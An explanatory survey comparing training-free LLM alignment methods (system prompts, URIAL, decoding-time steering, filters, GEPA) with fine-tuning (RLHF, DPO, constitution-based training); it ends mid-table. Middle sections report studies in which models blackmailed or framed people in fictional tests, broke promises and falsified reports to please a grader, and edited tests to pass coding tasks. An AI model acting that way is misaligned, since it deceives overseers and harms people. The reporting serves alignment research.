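# Training-free alignment of large language models: methods before, during and after decoding, compared with fine-tuning

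## What it means to align a model without changing its weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behavior depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually use fine-tuning to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or keep to a certain tone. They train the model further on example answers or on people's preferences between answers, which changes its weights. Training-free alignment aims for the same results without changing the weights. It adjusts the prompt, the choice of each word as the model writes, or the finished answer.

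*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic review of the field, gives three mostly practical reasons to avoid fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation and labeled data, it can overwrite what the model learned earlier, and it is impossible for users of a proprietary model who can't access its weights. The survey groups the alternatives by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the process by which a model produces text.

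### How a model writes, and where to step in

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network uses the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Researchers call this loop decoding. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

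The weights fix the probabilities, but the rule for picking a token is a separate choice. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes common rules, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and plain sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. Temperature adjusts sampling by dividing every logit by a number τ before the softmax. A τ near 0 approaches greedy decoding, 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and larger values flatten them. The choice of rule can greatly affect the output. In machine translation, Welleck and colleagues report, researchers who searched exactly for the single most probable output often got an empty string.

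Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that must not recommend investments. Before decoding, the bank can put a rule into the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the customer's message) or add a few sample conversations in which the assistant declines. During decoding, it can lower the logits of tokens that lead toward a recommendation, or alter the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes before the logits. After decoding, it can have a second program check the finished answer, and discard or rewrite the answer if it recommends an investment.

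Pan and colleagues call these places pre-decoding, in-decoding and post-decoding. The categories overlap a little. For example, a method called PICA shows the model worked examples and extracts a vector from its activations as it begins to answer. It then drops the examples and uses the vector to steer the rest of the answer. The survey classifies PICA as pre-decoding, though it acts mostly during decoding.

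### What counts as alignment

Pan and colleagues define alignment broadly, to include both functional and normative alignment. Functional alignment means that the model meets the needs of a particular application, or keeps its general abilities and up-to-date knowledge. Normative alignment covers safety, ethics and the law, as well as personal preferences, such as the style of answer that one user likes. Under this definition, a prompt that splits a hard translation into smaller steps and a filter that blocks instructions for building a weapon are both alignment methods.

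Normative and functional alignment can conflict. A model that refuses more dangerous requests may also start refusing harmless ones, which makes it safer but worse at its job. One prompting method in the survey resolves this conflict by instructing the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness. The survey concentrates on safety for lack of space, so it covers normative alignment better than functional alignment.

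### The target that fine-tuning and training-free methods share

To improve answers systematically, a method needs a way to measure how good they are. The usual measure is a reward r(x,y), a number that rates answer y to prompt x. It often comes from a reward model, which is trained to approximate human judgments of answers.

Maximizing the reward and nothing else leads somewhere odd. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution is then a model that gives only its highest-scoring answer, over and over. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from a reference model, the frozen model from which the method starts:

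maximize  E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the new distribution over answers, π_ref is the reference model's distribution, and E is the average over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π, and it measures how far π has moved from π_ref in units called nats. β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on fine-tuning, starts from this objective. It explains that the KL term keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the model's outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same objective but studies methods that leave the weights unchanged.

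The objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A toy case with three possible answers shows the effect.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
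|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Tilted probability, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Tilted probability, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the products are 0.6, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, about 2.15, gives the third row. The average reward rises from 0.5 to about 1.06, with a KL divergence of 0.30 nats. Halving β raises the average reward to 1.59 and the divergence to 1.06 nats. Always giving answer C would yield the full reward of 2, but with a divergence of 2.30 nats, so at β = 1 it would score −0.30 on the objective, compared with 0.5 for the reference model. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero after tilting, however high its reward.

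*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) shows that, in the notation used here, the objective for any π equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the objective means bringing π as close as possible to the tilted distribution π*. Korbak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and decoding-time methods are two ways of approximating this distribution. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to bring the model close to it, while decoding-time methods try to draw samples from it without changing the original model. On this view, a method can fail because the reward defines the wrong target or because the method approximates the right target badly.

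The formula does not cover every method in the survey. A system prompt, for example, has no explicit r or β, and nobody can calculate from its wording how much it will change the model's output.

### Why methods only approximate the target

In the toy case Z has three terms, but a real model has far too many possible answers to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to continue a text by ten tokens.

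Sampling token by token does not avoid this problem. The reward applies to the finished answer, so how much a token's probability should change depends on the endings it could lead to. Khalaf and colleagues show that drawing even one token from the tilted distribution requires a sum over every possible continuation. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) express the missing quantity as a "soft value". For a partial answer, this is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over all the endings that the reference model might produce. With the exact soft values, a method could sample from π* exactly by multiplying each token's probability by the exponential of the soft value of the answer with that token added, then rescaling. In practice, the soft values have to be estimated.

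Exact sampling is possible in principle by trial and error. A program draws an answer from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward; otherwise it draws again. Lowering β strengthens the alignment but makes exact sampling less feasible, because it takes more draws. In the toy case, the average is 3.4 draws at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5. Realistic problems can require far more draws. Madhow and colleagues analyze a step-by-step version that relies on estimated soft values. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, their worst-case bound is about 7 draws per step at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1.

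Every practical method therefore uses an approximation. Fine-tuning computes it once, during training, while training-free methods that use a reward compute one for each answer, either by estimating how a partial answer will turn out or by comparing a handful of finished ones.

### Grades of "training-free"

Methods labelled "training-free" involve quite different amounts of training. Some involve none at all. For example, the prompting method URIAL puts three worked examples and one system prompt before the user's question, and another method has the model check its own answer for harm.

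Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged but fit something small, such as a prompt or a vector, to data. AdaShield, which protects models that accept images, uses a second model to revise a defensive prompt repeatedly. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behavior. Researchers usually compute it by recording activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. The results of these methods depend on the examples used.

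In the methods that involve the most training, developers train a whole helper model while the main model stays frozen. Aligner trains a separate model to correct finished answers, and HarmAug compresses a large detector of harmful prompts into a smaller one. Pan and colleagues count methods at all three levels of training as training-free, which is consistent with their description, "without heavily retraining LLMs".

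The label "training-free" is so broad that the survey's general claims don't fit every method it covers. The survey credits these methods with avoiding training costs and often needing no labeled data, which is true of URIAL but much less so of Aligner. *SDA* (2025), which proposes a competing method, objects that Aligner needs additional training on preference data, which is not always feasible. The survey also lists as a general weakness that training-free methods cannot draw on large alignment datasets, but a trained corrector can. Since some of these methods do involve training, all they have in common is that the main model's weights do not change.

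A model aligned without changing its weights may already have had alignment training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that a model must be capable enough to respond to their techniques, and might therefore need fine-tuning first. The model they tested, Llama-2-7B-chat, had already gone through safety training. Khalaf and colleagues also describe the typical reference model as fine-tuned. In such cases the training-free method adds to earlier fine-tuning, and its results give little evidence of how well it would work on a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

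### What access each method needs

The methods a developer can use depend on how much of the model they can access. *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on auditing fine-tuned models, distinguishes black-box access to generated text only, grey-box access to next-token probabilities, and white-box access to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) instead groups token probabilities and some activations under grey-box access. Separating the two is useful for alignment methods, because a developer with access only to token probabilities can't directly change the activations that produced them.

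| Where the method acts | Typical form | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before decoding | Instructions, examples, rewritten requests | Text only |
| During decoding | Changing the probabilities of tokens | Token probabilities, and control over the choice of token |
| During decoding | Adding a steering vector | Internal activations |
| After decoding | Choosing, filtering or rewriting answers | Text only |

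Some in-decoding methods can work on closed models, although the survey's comparison marks them all as unusable there. Welleck and colleagues note that algorithms working on partial or whole answers, rather than single tokens, often need only black-box access, and some of the search methods that the survey places in this stage compare partial answers.

For methods that need token probabilities, though, the survey is mostly right about commercial interfaces. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, developers can add between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens and see at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, with support that varies by model. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support these probabilities. Anthropic's OpenAI-style interface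 ignores requests for token probabilities and for changes to logits, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, and its models from Claude 4.7 onward reject any temperature below 1.

Interfaces that return token probabilities can return too few for some methods. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), a paper on watermarking, reports that commercial interfaces commonly return probabilities for 20 tokens or fewer, while its own detector uses 40. *Diff Mining* notes that when two models are compared and each returns only its top five tokens, the two lists may hardly overlap. A decoding method that combines the scores of two models would have the same problem. These limits don't apply to the provider, which has full access to its own model and can run any of these methods itself.

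*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a preprint from May 2026, groups methods by where control is applied relative to the model. External controls include prompts, filters and decoding strategies. Internal manipulations act on the model's own computation, and orchestration has several models check or debate one another. The preprint treats decoding strategies as black-box methods that work on models available only through an interface, which is hard to reconcile with the restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also includes pruning, which changes the model by removing weights or whole components after training. Sorting methods by stage avoids both problems, but leaves no obvious place for groups of cooperating models.

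The preprint is firmer than the survey about what such methods can achieve alone. It argues that runtime control cannot replace a sound underlying model, because persistent questioning can recover knowledge that an intervention supposedly removed, and attackers learn to evade fixed detectors.

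## The case for changing the weights

Developers fine-tune a model when they want it to behave well without anything added around it. The usual recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages.

### From demonstrations to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and training adjusted the weights to make each token of those answers more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Base models learn from web text in the same way, but here people chose the text. The training set contained about 13,000 prompts.

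People usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them. The contractors therefore ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which only the difference between two rewards matters:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

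Here y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 for the preferred answer gives 73%. Training minimizes the average of −log P over the ranked pairs, which pushes the preferred answer's reward above the other's. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the judgments used to train the reward model were noisy.

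In the last stage, the model wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm changed the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty at each token discouraged the model from moving away from the supervised model, which served as the reference model. The tilted distribution is the solution to the resulting objective.

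Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. The second comparison is between fine-tuning and a training-free method, but it was unequal. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for a good prompt, while InstructGPT was trained on the work of 40 contractors. The test prompts also came from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

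### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a separate reward model and fresh answers from the language model throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without either. Taking the logarithm of the formula for the tilted distribution π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt. In the toy case with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the log-ratios at β = 1 are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is the original reward minus log Z ≈ 0.77, so the ranking of the answers and the gaps between them don't change.

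Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, log Z(x) cancels, and with it the sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute. What remains is a loss that a program can calculate from a pair of answers and two models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the new model π to minimize it:

L = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

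At the start, π equals π_ref, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest where the model's log-ratios put the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward. Anyone who can compute both models' probabilities can use it to score an answer without training a reward model. Any fine-tuned model that gives zero probability only where its reference does is the exact tilted distribution for its own implicit reward. Whether that reward matches what people want depends on the preference data and on how well training fitted the model to that data.

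In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summarization and single-turn dialogue. But a poor choice of loss can still do serious damage. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six preference methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that had already had instruction training. One method, ORPO, which adds a preference penalty to the supervised loss, cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. The other five, including PPO and DPO, left every model within about 0.3 points of its starting score, so they neither harmed nor improved the models much on this test.

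### What training offers that a wrapper cannot

Practitioners' first argument for fine-tuning is that it takes little computation compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself. That figure leaves out the contractors' work, but the training happens only once, whereas a long system prompt or a second model adds computation to every answer. How the totals compare depends on how much people use the model. A fine-tuned model also needs no wrapper at run time, so anyone who runs the weights gets the trained behavior, including people who would never install a filter.

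The stronger argument is that training can cover more situations than a prompt, which can hold only a limited number of rules and examples that someone has to think of. Training can draw on tens of thousands of situations, and the model can generalize beyond them. For example, more than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. However, Ouyang and colleagues showed this only with selected examples and did not measure how often it happened, and the model sometimes replied in English to a request in French.

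### Training on written principles

Recent work at OpenAI and Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of generalization. Both companies describe how they want a model to behave in a document and then train on material derived from it.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment. A capable reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policies, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then train the same model, or a weaker one, to produce that reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the first method to align reasoning models using curated reasoning data, and lists successors such as SafeChain and STAR-1.

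Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a long description of the character and values it wants them to have. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including conversations, answers and rankings of answers. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of principles with explanations because it believes a model will handle unfamiliar cases better if it has learned the reasons for a rule.

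Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested that theory in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put a model in fictional situations where it could advance its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 very similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated the example answers with added system prompt instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values and ethics, and deleted those instructions before training. Training on these answers lowered the rate to about 3%.

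Training on 3 million tokens of a very different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like situations. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of intended behavior before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

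These results are the best evidence for the coverage argument, since the training data hardly resembled the tests. They also make the distinction between fine-tuning and prompting less clear, because in both companies' methods a prompt first produces the good behavior and training then makes it the default.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it and Sonnet 4.5 were the two released models that Anthropic had trained on similar situations. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't rule out catastrophic autonomous actions.

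Neither company relies on the weights alone for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behavior and credits improvements ranging from pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI still monitors all of the model's tool use in its public products, which it says takes significant computing power. A trained model needs no wrapper for ordinary good behavior, but OpenAI does not rely on training alone where a rare failure could do serious harm.

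### What training can damage

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can weaken unrelated abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. After RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax". Strengthening the KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on two reading tests. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the models only on answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills those prompts don't exercise.

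Mixing in some of the original pretraining text worked better. It reduced the performance losses on every test without making labelers like the answers less, although the model still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and some of the reading tests. So forgetting depends partly on what else the developer trains on, and a developer without the pretraining data has a harder time preventing it.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reviewed ways of adapting models in *From Weights to Activations* and reached a similar conclusion. They describe full fine-tuning as reliable on its target task but prone to forgetting and unintended drift, and say RLHF often changes behavior globally when the aim was a targeted change. Both are hard to undo, whereas a developer can simply delete a system prompt. A common compromise, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains small additional matrices and leaves the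 original weights frozen, so a developer can remove the addition later. A developer who fine-tunes an aligned model for a new purpose also changes the same weights that hold its safety training.

Narrow training can also cause broad misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues and others in which models trained to cheat on their tasks also behaved badly on unrelated prompts. One remedy, inoculation prompting, narrows the gap between what the developer asks for and what training rewards. It helps only partly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that common remedies can hide the misbehavior until a cue in the context triggers it.

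### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a failure that would be hard to notice from test scores. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever its grader scores highly, and the grader may be a reward model or a set of automatic tests. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or it could learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader gives high scores only to what the developers intend.

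To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both sets describe only the preferences, not how a model behaves. If the copies then act differently, each favoring what the grader rewards in its documents, the original model was sensitive to the grader.

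The team applied this to checkpoints (copies saved at different points) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
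| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The larger change was therefore the increase in honesty when the grader supposedly rewarded it. The gap widened in the same way in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and made the grader's preference conflict with the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership and with the requirements of a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the influence of the grader's preference grew during training, while the relative influence of the other parties changed comparatively little. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the growth was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

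The same method gave another example of narrow training with broad effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On the choice between two ways of writing a loop, which has nothing to do with cheating, the grader's average pull rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account of the work, stresses that cheating and grader-seeking can each occur without the other.

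It is uncertain how much of this carries over to preference training. The o3 checkpoints came from a single run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and the tests were mostly short programming tasks. The results don't show that the released o3 behaved this way, or that learning from human comparisons has the same effect. RLHF shares the suspected cause, because it also rewards a model for whatever a grader scores highly. The study did not test DPO, and the argument applies less directly to its basic form, which learns from a fixed set of pairs and never scores the model's new answers.

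Anthropic's results are more hopeful but leave the same question open. Its better-aligned models kept their lead through later reinforcement learning, but Anthropic had chosen training environments that targeted harmlessness. The o3 run did not target harmlessness, and Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning for capabilities to keep growing.

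## Before decoding: instructions, examples and rewritten inputs

Fine-tuning makes good behavior a model's default, while the methods in this section try to elicit it with a better input. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a strong base model may need only the right context to act as an assistant, because pretraining has already given it the necessary knowledge. They compared the token choices of base and tuned models and found that most of the differences concerned style, so they tried to supply the style through the prompt.

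### URIAL: three examples instead of training

A base model continues whatever text it receives. After a bare question, it may repeat the question, invent further ones or add background instead of answering. Lin and colleagues get around this with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task or style from examples in its prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts the same text before every question:

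1. A system prompt, adapted from the one for Meta's Llama-2-chat, describes a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant.
2. Three worked examples follow. One question is about renewable energy, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and one asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money.
3. The user's question comes last, in the same layout, and the model continues with an answer.

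The researchers wrote the sample answers to resemble ChatGPT's. Each restates the question in a friendly way, gives details, using a numbered list where that suits the question, and ends with a short summary. The answer about the thieving friend comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests constructive alternatives. The whole text is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so a server can process it once and reuse the result for every question.

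To test URIAL, Lin and colleagues collected 1,000 instructions from existing datasets. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
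| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with no examples, only a template that marked where the question ended and the answer began. Plainly written examples raised this to 3.18. Examples chosen from a pool of 800,000 for their similarity to each question raised it to 3.72, still well below URIAL's 4.33. The style of the examples therefore seems to have mattered more than their relevance, although URIAL also had a system prompt. The choice of example questions mattered little, since a different set of three gave Mistral-7B almost the same score.

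The scoring suited URIAL because clarity and engagement depend heavily on presentation, and the graders came from the same company as the assistant whose style the examples copied. But URIAL also led on Llama-2-70B in helpfulness (4.72 against 4.50) and factuality (4.65 against 4.54), and human comparisons of answers agreed with the automatic ones 88% of the time. Lin and colleagues still expected coding, mathematics and interactive agents to need fine-tuning.

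### URIAL against better-tuned models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, a standard test in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-4-Base, which is GPT-4 before fine-tuning.

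| Base model | URIAL, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, first turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On Llama-2-70B, one of the models in the original study, URIAL nearly matched fine-tuning, with an average of 7.11 against 7.20. It fell far behind on Llama-3-70B, with 6.40 against 8.74, and on GPT-4-Base, with 6.50 against 8.99. Between the two Llama generations, the tuned model's first-turn score rose by 1.6 points and URIAL's by only 0.1. Later improvements in fine-tuning can't explain every gap, though, because the tuned GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and the tuned Llama-2-7B of the same year beat URIAL by 6.53 to 4.83. On this test, then, URIAL came close to only some of the tuned models of 2023. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier,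 so the exact gaps may not apply to newer ones.

URIAL did worst on follow-up questions, probably because each of its examples contains a single exchange. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of URIAL separately and found that much of its success came from decoding. The URIAL code uses greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. With those settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling sometimes picks improbable tokens, which are often bad ones in a base model. The tuned model scored about the same under every setting, so part of the effect of fine-tuning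 is to keep random sampling from lowering scores. URIAL's written rules had little effect on scores.

The examples did have to make sense. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the three URIAL questions with various answers and measured its first-turn score:

| Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25 |
| Questions with correct answers | 6.95 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.69 |
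| Questions with answers from unrelated categories | 3.73 |

In open-ended conversation, the model copies how an answer relates to its question as well as how the answer looks, so swapping the answers among six examples cut the score to 2.13. In earlier research on classification, by contrast, examples with random labels worked almost as well as those with correct labels.

Using more than three examples helps only up to a point. When Zhao and colleagues added examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality question-and-answer pairs, first-turn scores stopped rising after 10 to 30. Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. A search for the three best additions to URIAL raised Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, against 8.27 for the tuned version. But the search selected examples by their MT-Bench scores, and the gains on a second benchmark were smaller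 and less consistent.

In these comparisons, fine-tuning used far more data than the few examples given in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same SkillMix examples, either in the prompt or as training data. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, first-turn scores were almost identical up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. But fine-tuning was clearly better on second turns throughout, even though the training examples had only one turn. Prompting therefore suits developers with a few dozen good examples and short conversations.

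### Other ways to change the input

Most deployed models have already been fine-tuned, and a system prompt adjusts the resulting behavior. Pan and colleagues describe a variant called a self-reminder, which wraps the user's message in instructions to respond responsibly.

A fixed system prompt is awkward for rules that differ between countries or change often. A method called OPO keeps written rules in a collection outside the model, retrieves the ones relevant to each request and adds them to the prompt. A bank using it could respond to a new regulation by editing a document. But the method fails if retrieval misses the relevant rule or the model misapplies it.

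Other methods rewrite the user's request. BPO rephrases it into a form the model handles better, and P-Aligner rewrites it according to a set of principles. A vague question about a medicine might become a request for its uses, usual doses and risks. However, the rewriter may change what the user meant. A general-purpose model with suitable instructions could do the rewriting without training, but a specialized rewriter would need to be trained. Pan and colleagues do not specify which kind BPO and P-Aligner use.

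CoSA lets a developer describe the applicable safety rules in a "safety config" at run time. Changing the rules requires no retraining, but the model must be good at following such descriptions, and it may need fine-tuning for that. It is also unclear from the survey whether CoSA's models were fine-tuned in this way. Pan and colleagues note that the method covers only safety, and that there has been little research on how well input methods carry over to other cultures, situations and models.

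Detectors screen the input before the main model answers. CIDER checks images for hidden attacks by comparing their meaning with that of the accompanying text. Token Highlighter finds the tokens most responsible for an attempt to bypass a model's safety training and weakens their influence. VLMGuard learns to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using unlabeled user prompts, so it is still a fitted helper. Because a detector works separately from the main model, it doesn't depend on how well that model follows instructions. However, it checks only the request, so it can't catch a bad answer to a harmless one.

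### Revising the prompt from feedback

Writing a good prompt by hand takes trial and error, which a program can automate. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that starts with a simple prompt and repeats three steps until it has used up a fixed budget:

1. A program picks a prompt from a pool of candidates and runs the model with it on a few training tasks.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. It then writes a revised prompt.
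3. The program runs the same tasks with the revised prompt. If the average score improves, the new prompt joins the pool, and the program scores it on a separate validation set.

At the end, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set. In step 1, it chooses among the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, favoring those that lead on more tasks, because always picking the best prompt so far could leave the search stuck refining one idea. Over four tasks, this rule improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best prompt.

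Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two of five answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Training changes the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely. GRPO uses only these numbers as feedback. Agrawal and colleagues argue that text about what went wrong carries much more information than a single score, so a model can learn more from each attempt.

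Both methods were tested on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. For each task, GRPO had 24,000 rollouts, each consisting of one attempt and its score.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against sources) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
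| PUPA (delegating requests while protecting privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
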